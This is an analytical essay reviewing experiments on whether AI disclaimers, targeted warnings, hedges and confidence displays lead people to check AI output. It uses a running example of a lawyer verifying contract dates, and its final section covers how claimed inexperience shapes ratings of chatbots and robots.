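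It also matters whether reviewers can do anything useful with their doubts. In the tissue task, the evidence was on the screen and people working alone got 96% of the critical pictures right, so someone who doubted the AI only had to look carefully. Peters and Scharlau's participants had an average d′ of 0.95 when working alone, which means about 68% correct for someone who doesn't favor either answer. The AI was right about 80% of the time over the whole session. The cautious instruction recommended intuition, but a typical participant who trusted intuition over the AI would have done worse on most of the images.

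That experiment also had no group without a warning, since everyone read that the AI could make errors. It shows that a stronger warning added nothing useful to a mild one, but not that warnings in general make people perform worse. Readers might infer the broader claim from the paper's title, which asks whether distrust is helpful.

Vicente and Matute used the same task and the same warning in their second and third experiments, but got a large effect in the second and almost none in the third. Nothing above explains the difference, which is most likely due to chance. Participants varied a great deal, and by a rough calculation from the reported spread, the effect in the third experiment could be anywhere from 9 points more errors to 15 points fewer. The second experiment's reduction of about 13 points is within that range. Weighted by sample size, the average reduction across the two experiments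 is about 8 points, which would be useful but is much smaller than the roughly 30-point difference between people with the AI and people without it.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects, but they base this on only three of their 18 studies (Spearing's, Kıyak's and Bo's). The other experiments support "mixed" more than "weak". General warnings seem most likely to help people who think too highly of the AI and can see the evidence for themselves. They will probably help less when an experienced user has a hard question, which is almost the opposite situation and the one where a reviewer most needs help.

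### Telling reviewers where to look

A targeted warning saves effort as well as raising doubts. Suppose 20 of the lawyer's 100 dates are wrong, and 15 of those are among the 25 contracts with later amendments. If a general warning leads the lawyer to expect the true error rate, p is 0.20 for every date. That is above the break-even point of 0.10 from the earlier example, so the lawyer checks all 100. Each check takes 4 minutes and has an 80% chance of catching an error, so the lawyer spends 400 minutes and finds about 16 errors.

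If the warning names amendments as the weak spot, p is 0.60 for those 25 contracts and below 0.07 for the others. The lawyer checks only the 25 and finds about 12 errors in 100 minutes, which is three quarters of the benefit in a quarter of the time. But about eight wrong dates remain instead of four, and five of them are in contracts that the lawyer now has less reason to open. The warning also has to stay accurate. If an update fixes the problem with amendments but introduces one with leap years, a lawyer who follows the old warning will check the wrong contracts.

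Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested descriptions of this kind in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023). They argue that a description should be actionable, simple and significant. An actionable description helps people decide whether to rely on the AI and, if it is wrong, what to do instead. A simple one is short enough to remember, and a significant one covers the AI's most common behaviors or those with the worst consequences. "The AI may misread complex documents" isn't actionable, because the lawyer can't tell from it which documents count as complex or what the AI gets wrong in them.

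Blanchard and colleagues report that the descriptions improved error detection and appropriate reliance in three domains. They consider this more promising than the results for general warnings, but note that there is little evidence. People may have detected more errors because they checked more often, or because they checked as often as before but knew what to look for. The second explanation would mean a higher d in the checking inequality, and it would make targeted warnings useful even to people who are already skeptical.

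Naming an AI's weaknesses does not always stop people from following its wrong advice. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Vered and colleagues in which participants read about an AI's limitations and possible sources of error, and were told they could change or contradict its advice. They still followed its incorrect recommendations. A list of possible sources of error is more specific than "AI can make mistakes", but it may not help people recognize the next wrong answer. A fair test would give one group a general warning and another a targeted one on the same task, include errors both inside and outside the named weak spot, and record what each group opened to check the AI's work.

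### Being told about errors and seeing them

People may learn more from seeing an AI fail than from being told that it can. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Half were only told that the aid could fail, while the other half saw it fail during training. The researchers measured verification directly, which few experiments do, by recording how much of the relevant information each person looked at before accepting a diagnosis. People who had seen failures checked more, although participants in general still checked too little. With 12 people in each group, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

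Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found a similar result for how much people used an AI, though not for how closely they checked it. The 577 participants worked with a generative AI that made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its diagrams. People who saw more errors used it less. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, although a failure on an easy task might seem a worse sign. People learned from experience that the AI was unreliable, but that doesn't mean they learned where it was unreliable.

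People can learn from experience only about errors they recognize, and the emissions workers in Beck and colleagues' study may not have recognized the errors in their task. Anyone training reviewers on an AI's past mistakes would therefore need to show them the correct answers too.

Longer instruction doesn't fully protect people either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For some of them, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions, and those physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than colleagues who received suggestions without errors. The course may still have helped, but the trial couldn't test this because all 44 had taken it.

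### When the warning is always there

People may well habituate to a notice that appears under every answer, responding to it less and less. If 5% of answers are wrong, a reader who checks each one will find no error 19 times out of 20. Bo and colleagues call this problem alarm fatigue, and they expect disclaimers to work best for new users or in short interactions. Their participants answered only four questions, however, so the experiment did not test how people respond to a disclaimer they have seen a hundred times. *The Transparency Trap* also leaves the effect of repeated exposure to future work.

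A warning's effect may fade even within a quarter of an hour. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, errors on the critical pictures rose from the first half of the assisted phase to the second in both groups with the AI, whether or not they had read the warning. In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" group followed the AI at a steady rate, while the group with no information followed it more and more. People in all three experiments read the warning only once, at the start, so any fading could mean that they forgot it. The experiments also can't show how people respond to seeing the same warning for months.

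A standing notice could lose its effect in two ways. The reviewer may stop taking it in, which is habituation proper, or may still read it but have learned from a run of correct answers that errors are rare, as in the example of the lawyer who stops checking after six checks that found no errors. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents described something like the second process, saying they checked at first but became "more trusting" with extended use.

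Moving a notice, rewording it or showing it less often might help with habituation, but a reviewer who has learned that errors are rare needs a reason to think that this answer is riskier than the previous ones. Bo and colleagues suggest showing disclaimers only where error rates are particularly high, which could help with both problems if the developer can identify those places.

### What the law asks for

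The European Union's AI Act requires more than a general warning, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 13, providers must supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect it. These instructions are much closer to a targeted warning than to "AI can make mistakes", but they go to the organization that uses the system and may never reach the person who reviews a particular answer.

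Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. The experiments suggest that awareness is the easiest of these to achieve and helps least on its own. These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

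Some companies may hope that a disclaimer will protect them in court. Commentators often challenge this idea by citing *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian tribunal decision about a passenger who relied on wrong information from the airline's chatbot. Blanchard and colleagues cite it as a sign that disclosure offers limited protection. But in their account, the airline didn't defend itself by pointing to a warning that the chatbot could be wrong. It argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected that argument and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

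The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether a clear notice beside the answer would have helped Air Canada. It does suggest a company can't count on customers to compare one part of its website with another, which is roughly what they would have to do to follow a warning like "check important information". Professionals are in a different position, since courts in several countries have sanctioned lawyers for filing documents with citations that an AI made up, and treated this as the lawyers' own failure to verify. A public database that Blanchard and colleagues cite listed 1,434 cases of AI hallucinations in legal proceedings by May 2026.

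## Hedges attached to particular answers

Reviewers can use hedges on particular answers, unlike a general warning, to decide which answers to check first. This can lead them to find more or fewer errors with the same number of checks.

Suppose again that 20 of the lawyer's 100 dates are wrong and that checking a wrong date reveals the error 80% of the time. This time the lawyer can make only 40 checks. The AI has hedged 30 of the dates, so the lawyer checks those and a random 10 of the other 70.

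| Wrong dates among the 30 hedged ones | Errors found among hedged dates | Errors found among the others | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9.6 | 0.9 | 10.5 |
| 6, as expected if the hedges are random | 4.8 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

With no hedges, 40 checks on randomly chosen dates would also find 6.4 errors. The lawyer makes 40 checks in every row, so an experimenter who only counted checks would see no difference between hedges that help a lot and hedges that do serious harm. A hedge's value depends on both whether reviewers act on it and whether the hedged answer is wrong.

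### Randomly placed hedges

Much of the later work builds on *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an experiment that looked only at how people react to hedges, which it placed at random. The researchers asked 404 US online workers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups also saw responses attributed to a fictional search engine. The researchers took these responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and chose the questions so that four of the eight responses were wrong.

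One group saw AI responses without hedges. In the second group, half the responses opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In the third, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group had no AI. All four groups could use other sources.

| | Plain responses | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
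| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Reported searching the internet themselves | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57 |

Compared with plain responses, first-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy, and both differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same direction, but they were not significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the choice of words matters, but their evidence is weak because the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. The two kinds did differ in people's willingness to use the system, which was lowest with first-person hedges.

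People with no AI were the most accurate. This is weak evidence about AI search in general, because the AI tested got half of its yes-or-no answers wrong, which is no better than guessing.

The evidence on checking is mixed. The three groups with an AI did not differ significantly in time spent, clicks on the linked sources or their own searching. Within the first-person group, however, people reported doing their own search significantly more often for hedged responses (34.1%) than for unhedged ones (23.0%). They clicked links less often for hedged responses (9.9%) than for unhedged ones (14.3%), but this difference was not significant.

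The searching figures are self-reported, and other data from the same experiment suggest that such reports may be inaccurate. In the logs, people opened a link for 31% to 35% of responses, depending on the group, but they said that reading the linked sources had contributed to 64% to 72% of their answers. One participant had only compared the link's title with the AI's answer. Exaggeration could explain why people reported more searching on hedged responses than on unhedged ones, but only if they exaggerated more on the hedged ones, perhaps because noticing a hedge made them feel that they ought to have searched.

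People in the first-person group judged hedged and unhedged responses about equally well, and seem to have judged both better than people who saw only plain responses did. The plain-response group rejected 33.0% of the AI's wrong answers and 11.5% of its right ones (a d′ of about 0.76). The first-person group rejected 52.0% of wrong answers and 10.8% of right ones when the response carried a hedge (a d′ of about 1.29), and 43.6% and 7.8% when it didn't (about 1.26).

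Seeing the AI admit doubt on some questions may have made people more careful with all of them, as a general warning might. The pattern is only suggestive, because it comes from rough calculations using estimates with wide margins of error. If it is real, even a badly placed hedge can do some good. The impersonal hedges seem instead to have made people more likely to reject any answer. With an impersonal hedge, people rejected more of the wrong answers (48.0%, up from 32.8%) but also more of the right ones (16.9%, up from 5.2%).

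Of the 186 participants who had seen hedges, 102 thought the system hedged because it couldn't find or understand a clear answer, and five thought it was encouraging them to check. A few saw a motive, such as "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong". Another participant wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time". That assumption is risky with some models, which make three-quarters or more of their errors without hedging.

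### Hedges placed on errors

Placing hedges at random can't show how much well-aimed hedges would help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared hedges that fell only on errors with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty. The study used recordings of a game in which a person describes a puzzle piece and an AI, GPT-4.1, tries to pick it from a set of 24. The person can't see the pieces or the AI's choice. The 210 participants read these exchanges and said what they would do in the person's place. They could accept the AI's move, undo it, ask the AI to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction.

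The AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time. Each participant saw one of five versions. The d′ values below are calculated from the group averages, with anything other than acceptance counted as a rejection.

| What participants saw | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78% | 79% | 0.02 |
| The message with a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% | 0.61 |
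| The description, with hedges only on errors | 36% | 74% | 0.98 |
| The description, with hedges from the AI's own uncertainty | 50% | 60% | 0.25 |
| The original message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% | 0.90 |

With the original message, participants couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A precise description helped because participants could compare it with the instruction. Adding perfectly targeted hedges reduced acceptance of wrong moves by about the same amount again, to roughly the rate among people who could see the board.

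The researchers put these hedges on only about half of the errors. Acceptance of the hedged errors fell from 59% with the description alone to 34%. Acceptance of the unhedged errors also fell, from 51% to 37%, even though people might have taken the lack of a hedge as a sign that a move was right. Acceptance of right moves did not change significantly.

Nobody could build a product with hedges like these, because placing them requires knowing which moves are wrong. For a more realistic version, Poelitz and colleagues asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when its answer spread the probability widely enough over the pieces. Of the 42 moves that got a hedge, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves, so the hedges were close to random.

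The results were correspondingly poor. Acceptance of correct moves that carried a hedge fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of hedged errors fell from 57% to 41%, not a significant change. Acceptance of unhedged errors rose from 56% to 62%.

That last figure is weak evidence that the absence of a hedge reassures people about wrong answers, though such an effect would matter a lot if it were real. Poelitz and colleagues found no significant differences between this group and the one that saw only descriptions, and the same figure changed in the opposite direction when the hedges were perfectly aimed. The fall from 87% to 49% is much larger, but it is based on only 13 moves, and the researchers report it without a significance test.

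Their conclusion that a model's own hedges "can do more harm than good" is plausible but not established. Participants accepted right moves more often than wrong ones by 10 points with those hedges and by 21.5 points with the description alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence that the model's own hedges do worse than perfectly aimed ones is stronger, because the gap with perfectly aimed hedges was 37 points. Both kinds of hedge lowered participants' threshold for rejecting a move by about the same amount, but only the well-aimed ones seem to have improved their ability to tell right moves from wrong ones.

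Poelitz and colleagues also say that hedging did not improve accuracy in the search-engine experiment. This fits the comparison within the first-person group, where people answered 75.7% of hedged questions and 73.6% of unhedged ones correctly, but not the comparison between groups, which is the main result Kim and colleagues report.

These responses are all stated intentions. Participants didn't play the game, and someone who chooses "ask the AI to verify" on a form may not do so in practice.

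### How well models' hedges match their errors

Most chatbots' hedges are partly reliable. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable they are when nobody prompts the model to hedge. They put 142 factual questions to five models with publicly available weights, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, asking each question once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

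The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge was weak evidence of an error. Sadi and colleagues summarize this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less certain than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. The models' wording scored 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

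If the AI in the lawyer's office hedged at these rates, it would hedge about five of the 20 wrong dates and nine of the 80 right ones. If the lawyer checked the hedged dates first, the same 40 checks would find about 7.6 errors, slightly more than the 6.4 found without hedges. But the lawyer might stop after checking the 14 hedged dates. That would catch only four errors and leave 16 in the calendar, 15 of them on unhedged dates.

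An answer's wording can reveal little about whether the model was guessing. When a question was missing a detail, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the full questions. Yet they hedged wrong answers at about the same rate in both cases (27.3% and 22.3%, not a significant difference). They mentioned the missing context or stated their assumptions in only 5.7% of their answers to the incomplete questions.

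The 75.3% figure probably overstates the problem somewhat. Sadi and colleagues counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but treated "likely" and "generally" as plain statements, so the lawyer's "probably 1 March" might not have counted as a hedge. They also told the models to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging. The share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. The researchers tested none of the leading proprietary systems.

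Some errors are hard for a model to hedge because its uncertainty doesn't rise. In the puzzle research, Poelitz and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on the same kind of task. Vaguer instructions led to more errors, and the models' stated beliefs became less certain, as they should. Adding pieces that looked like the right one raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed the models' uncertainty. The models often shifted their belief to one wrong piece, about as confidently as before, instead of dividing it among the lookalikes. Similarly, an AI reading a contract with both a signing date and an effective date might pick the wrong one without registering any doubt.

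Poelitz and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the models hedged whenever their uncertainty was above its median. The hedges would cover 57% to 68% of the wrong moves, but also 41% to 48% of the right ones. Hedges of that quality would raise the number of errors the lawyer finds to about eight. In practice, the models rarely expressed doubt. They asked for clarification after 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions, depending on the model, and used a generic hedge less than 1% of the time.

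### How people read the wording

A model's internal confidence may be a better guide to its errors than its wording is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) estimated a model's internal confidence from the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. For short-answer questions, they used the probability it assigned to "true" when asked whether its answer was true or false. They showed 301 people the answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now several generations old.

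When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. Their judgments were also a less accurate guide to which answers were right than the models' internal confidence. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations' opening words and length. The explanations opened with "I am not sure the answer is A", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", according to a UC Irvine summary (2025).

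People's estimates rose with each step up in the model's stated confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, their estimates came closer to its true accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So people respond appropriately to accurate hedges, at least when asked for a probability. But they didn't have to decide whether to look anything up, so the study doesn't show that hedges would lead them to check.

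Longer explanations also made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. This could weaken the effect of a hedge in a real chatbot, where a single "I'm not sure" may come before several paragraphs of fluent detail.

The effect of a hedge also depends on how common hedges are. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual participants difficult geography questions, each with the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. This choice comes closer to measuring verification than a trust rating does, although nobody looked anything up.

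Each person saw half the questions in English and half in French, German or Japanese. People were more willing to rely on the AI in Japanese than in English, whether it sounded sure or unsure. Japanese speakers use expressions like "I think" and "maybe" more routinely, and the AI did too. When the researchers had GPT-4o express certainty or uncertainty in every answer, 59% of its Japanese answers used a weak expression, compared with about 4% in English. Readers who see hedges this often have good reason to give each one less weight.

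People may trust an answer most when it contains no expression of confidence. Rathi and colleagues report that people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones such as "It's definitely". Models usually produce plain statements. One suggested cause is training on human ratings, since raters tend to prefer answers that sound certain.

With enough experience, people can learn how reliable a particular system's hedges are. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) found that people who repeatedly saw an AI's confidence signals adjusted how they interpreted them. Their model of this learning has two parts, baseline trust (how far a person believes the AI regardless of its stated confidence) and sensitivity to confidence (how much the stated confidence changes that belief).

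A mistake can change how much a person trusts an AI's answers or how much they trust its hedges, and the two can call for different responses. A lawyer who finds several wrong dates that the AI didn't hedge might reasonably conclude that all the dates need more checking, that the hedges are uninformative, or both. But people can only learn this way if they find out which answers were wrong. A lawyer may take two years to discover that a renewal date was wrong, and by then the company has probably changed systems.

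### From doubt to checking

The most striking result on checking comes from a six-person pilot study at Seoul National University, which Sohn, Hong and Park report in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*. Participants decided whether to adopt a chatbot's answers to quiz questions. They could click a button to open each answer's source but couldn't search elsewhere. They opened the source 30% of the time when the answer had no hedge and 70% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure".

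This is a direct measure of verification, which makes it valuable, but six people are too few to establish the size of the effect. The conditions also favored checking, because the source was one click away and participants had few other ways to act on their doubts.

The study's figures on what people did after checking are hard to reconcile. Half of the sources were unrelated to the answer. The published numbers imply that when people did not open the source, they adopted about 90% or more of the answers with an unrelated source, but only about 60% of those with a relevant one. They should have had little basis for treating the two differently. The rise in clicks may still be real, but the claim that hedges helped people reject badly sourced answers needs testing in a larger study.

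A much larger experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found that showing uncertainty can reduce checking. It also used difficult medical questions, with four right and four wrong AI responses, and logged both link clicks and internet searches. Its 192 participants saw either no uncertainty information or one of three displays: a single bar for the whole response, a diagram that gave a percentage for each argument behind the answer, or shading on individual words. These displays serve a similar purpose to worded hedges.

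| | No display | Diagram of arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Responses for which people clicked a link | 55.7% | 31.8% |
| Responses for which people searched the internet | 34.2% | 24.7% |
| Same answer as the AI | 67.4% | 66.9% |
| Correct answers | 65.7% | 64.6% |

The diagram reduced both kinds of outside checking but did not significantly change agreement or accuracy. The researchers suggest that people treated studying the diagram as a way to check the answer. One participant felt no need to look further because "the AI tool summarized all key information". In the lawyer's office, this would be like studying the AI's notes on contract 37 without opening the contract.

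The overall drop in checking is less alarming than it looks, however, because much of the lost searching seems to have been on responses that were right anyway. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* reports that people with the diagram searched for 33.9% of the wrong responses and 15.7% of the right ones, while people with no display searched for 34.2% of responses on average. Link clicks fell for wrong responses as well, so the diagram didn't only remove unnecessary checks.

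Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0% but didn't significantly change checking. The single bar made people less confident in their own answers but didn't significantly change agreement or overall checking.

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy. One possible reason is that the researchers didn't adjust the AI's uncertainty estimates to match its real error rate. Another is that the questions were hard to settle even with a search. One participant who described checking carefully and feeling very confident got only half the answers right.

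Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy that points to the same difficulty. People accepted an AI's high-confidence recommendations more often than its low-confidence ones, but their decisions were no better, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. In the checking inequality, a hedge raises p for one answer, but that helps only if d is high enough for the reviewer to find the error. The lawyer can usually settle a doubtful date by opening the contract, but someone who asks a chatbot about a rare disease may have no equally conclusive source to check.

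### Hedges in real conversations

People in all of these experiments knew they were taking part in research, and most had not chosen the question themselves. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analyzed 489,283 exchanges from real use, each consisting of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The exchanges came from two collections of conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to contribute. A language model sorted the users' replies into types. In about three-quarters of the exchanges, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, and in 28.7% of those the user questioned it in some way.

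Biswas and Lin distinguish checking, which means asking the chatbot for evidence or confirmation (as in "Are you sure?"), from challenging, which means disputing the answer or offering a correction. Both were slightly more common when answers expressed uncertainty, with relative risk ratios of 1.10 for checking and 1.04 for challenging. At a ratio of 1.10, if ten users checked for every 100 who accepted an answer that expressed no uncertainty, about 11 would check for every 100 who accepted one that did.

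That is a far smaller difference than the jump from 30% to 70% in the pilot study, but the two figures measure different things. Biswas and Lin could see only what users typed to the chatbot. A user who types "Are you sure?" is asking the same system that may have made the mistake, which hardly counts as verification. Users who read a hedge and searched the web would be counted as accepting the answer if they came back satisfied, and wouldn't appear in the data if they never came back.

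The hedges were different too. The researchers searched whole answers for words and phrases that express uncertainty, and found them in 62% of answers from Grok, xAI's chatbot. A "might" somewhere in a long answer is much less noticeable than an opening "I'm not sure", and often isn't about the claim the user cares about. Only 1.33% of the answers that users responded to contained a web address, although 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority.

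Even a precise association wouldn't show that hedges cause checking. Hard questions probably lead chatbots to hedge more and users to check more, so hedging and checking would be correlated even if nobody paid attention to the hedges. Users who distrust an answer may also phrase their questions in a way that draws a more cautious response. Biswas and Lin adjusted for the topic and purpose of the user's first message, the model, the length of the answer and its position in the conversation. They had no measure of how hard the question was or whether the answer was wrong, so they did not adjust for either.

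Both problems would make the effect of hedges look larger than it is, but the missing web searches could make it look smaller. The true effect could therefore be well above or below 10%.

The association also varied with the task. When users wanted technical help, uncertainty was associated with more checking (1.08) but less challenging (0.86), compared with accepting the answer. Users fixing a computer problem may respond to a hedge by asking a diagnostic question instead of arguing, though the data can't confirm this. A chatbot company could test the effect directly by removing hedges from a random share of answers and recording which sources users open next.

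## Claimed inexperience and lenient grading

When an AI hedges about a particular contract, a lawyer can open that contract and check. An introduction such as "I'm new to contracts and still learning, so please bear with me" gives the lawyer no particular contract to check, but it may affect whether the lawyer lets a wrong date stand after finding it. The lawyer might make allowances, as many people would for a trainee, or might take the error as confirmation that the list is as poor as expected.

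### Assimilation and contrast

Psychologists explain these reactions with two theories, assimilation and contrast. Under assimilation, people see what they were told to expect, so a lawyer who expects a beginner's work finds the list worse than it is. Under contrast, people judge by the gap between expectation and experience, so the lawyer's low expectations make the same list look good. Sherif, Taub and Hovland showed both effects in 1958 by asking people to judge how heavy different weights were. A reference weight similar in heaviness to the others drew judgments toward it, while a much heavier one pushed them away.

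The two theories can be written as simple formulas. Let X be the score the lawyer would give the list with no introduction, and E the score the lawyer expects after reading one. The score the lawyer actually gives, J, is then

J = X + a(E − X) under assimilation

J = X − b(E − X) under contrast

where a and b are numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how strong each effect is. Suppose X is 80 out of 100, and a and b are both 0.3. If the AI introduces itself as an experienced professional, E is 90, and if it introduces itself as a beginner, E is 60. Under assimilation, the professional's list scores 83 and the beginner's 74. Under contrast, the professional's scores 77 and the beginner's 86. Contrast favors the beginner even when the list is worse than expected. If X is only 50, the beginner's list scores 47 and the professional's 38.

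Both theories are about how good the work seems, and neither predicts whether the lawyer will open more contracts.

### A travel assistant called a toddler

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known test of the two theories on a chatbot. In its first study, 140 US online workers planned a vacation by text with what they believed was an AI. They had to compare New York, Berlin and Paris, then choose a hotel and flights from Montreal. The "AI" was one of five customer-support professionals, who looked up answers in a fixed database and apologized when a question went beyond it. The professionals didn't know how the researchers had described the AI to each participant.

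Some participants read no description. The others read that the bot was "modeled after" one of four characters. Two suggested low competence ("toddler" and "inexperienced teenager") and two suggested high competence ("trained professional travel assistant" and "shrewd travel executive"). Participants rated the bot from 1 to 5.

| | Low-competence labels | High-competence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Usability expected beforehand | 2.41 | 3.10 |
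| Usability afterwards | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to adopt | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Desire to cooperate | 4.39 | 3.69 |

The labels worked as intended at first, since people expected less of an AI labeled a toddler or a teenager. After the conversation, the order of the ratings reversed, as contrast predicts. In the formula above, b would be about 0.64, because a label that lowered expected usability by 0.69 points raised the later rating by 0.44.

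In Khadpe and colleagues' usability ratings, people who had read a high-competence label rated the assistant higher afterwards than they had expected to (3.58 against 3.10). They too seem to have been pleasantly surprised, though less so. Khadpe and colleagues also write that the assistant fell short of the expectations the high-competence labels created, but these ratings don't show that.

A label's warmth had a different effect from its competence. People expected the toddler and the trained professional to be warmer than the teenager and the executive, and were more willing to cooperate with them afterwards (4.23 against 3.85). People also wrote more to the warmer pair and talked to them for about four minutes longer. A request like "please bear with me" probably sounds warm as well as inexperienced, so it would be hard to tell from an experiment that used it whether the warmth or the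 inexperience had made reviewers kinder.

A second study used five labels, all fairly warm, with about 20 people for each. Intention to adopt was 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for a "young student", 3.45 for a "recent graduate" and 3.35 for the trained professional. The toddler's score was significantly higher than the other three, and no other difference was significant. Desire to cooperate didn't fall steadily as competence rose. It was lowest for a "middle schooler" (3.52), below the trained professional (3.87).

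This matters because an AI that describes itself as new to contracts sounds much more like a recent graduate than a toddler. The evidence that such a mild claim raises ratings is thin. It may not raise them if contrast appears only when the reference is far from the thing being judged, as in the weights experiment. However, the "inexperienced teenager" in the first study is some evidence that a milder claim can raise ratings. If the toddler had produced the whole effect, low competence would have helped only when the label was also warm, and Khadpe and colleagues found no sign of that.

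In a third study, 80 people rated a described system without using it. They were much less willing to try one with a low-competence label (1.50 against 2.95). They also scored it lower on a measure that combined willingness to cooperate with willingness to tolerate its errors (1.58 against 2.80). This was the only measure of error tolerance in the three studies, and its results are evidence against leniency. People might become more tolerant after a system labeled a "toddler" has worked well for them, but the researchers didn't ask about tolerating errors after people had used a system.

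Khadpe and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people are "less forgiving" of mistakes by systems that seem highly competent. This is their interpretation of the ratings, since they didn't plant any errors or vary how many the assistant made. They recommend that later studies try a less competent assistant and one that fails at the task. Participants were also customers rather than reviewers, and someone who is happy with a hotel and two flights has no particular reason to check whether the database had cheaper options.

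The study's age is another reason for caution. In 2020 few people had planned a trip with a capable chatbot, so a one-line description could shape much of what they expected. A lawyer who uses AI every day has plenty of other evidence of its ability, so its claim to be a beginner may hardly change their expectations.

The researchers advised designers to attract users with a competent image and then lower expectations once the conversation starts. Their example includes the words "I'm still learning how to best respond to questions like yours". This is reasonable advice for keeping customers satisfied. But a designer who follows it chooses the statement for its effect on ratings, whether or not the AI makes more mistakes than its rivals, so a reviewer would be wrong to read it as information about the error rate.

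### Robots that make visible mistakes

The travel assistant did its job well. Experiments with robots are closer to the lawyer's situation, because in some of them the robot makes a mistake.

In *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services* (2010), Lee, Kiesler and colleagues gave 317 people an illustrated story about someone who asks a robot to fetch a Coke. In most versions, the robot brings a Sprite instead. In half of these, it had said beforehand, "OK, but it might be hard to identify Coke from other sodas." Participants rated the robot and the service on five-point scales.

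| | No forewarning | Forewarning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's competence | 3.03 | 3.27 |
| Trust in the robot | 2.73 | 3.01 |
| Liking for the robot | 3.28 | 3.61 |
| Quality of the service | 2.54 | 2.62 |
| Chris's satisfaction | 2.33 | 2.52 |
| Chris's willingness to use it again | 2.94 | 2.97 |

All the participants in the table had read about the same wrong drink, so the higher ratings can't come from missing the mistake. This is a cleaner example of leniency than the travel study, though the effect is small. The robot's competence rating was 4.01 when it made no mistake, so the forewarning reversed only about a quarter of the drop caused by the mistake.

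The forewarning also improved ratings of the robot more than ratings of the service. Lee and colleagues report a statistically significant rise in service quality, but it was only 0.08 points, and willingness to use the robot again barely changed. The questions may partly explain the difference, since people rated the robot for themselves but answered about satisfaction and future use on Chris's behalf. Still, a lawyer could feel kindly toward a modest AI and correct its wrong dates anyway.

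The robot's reply named the exact mistake it later made, so it was closer to a targeted warning than to a general claim of inexperience like "I'm still learning," which doesn't predict any particular mistake. Participants may have given the robot credit for an accurate prediction.

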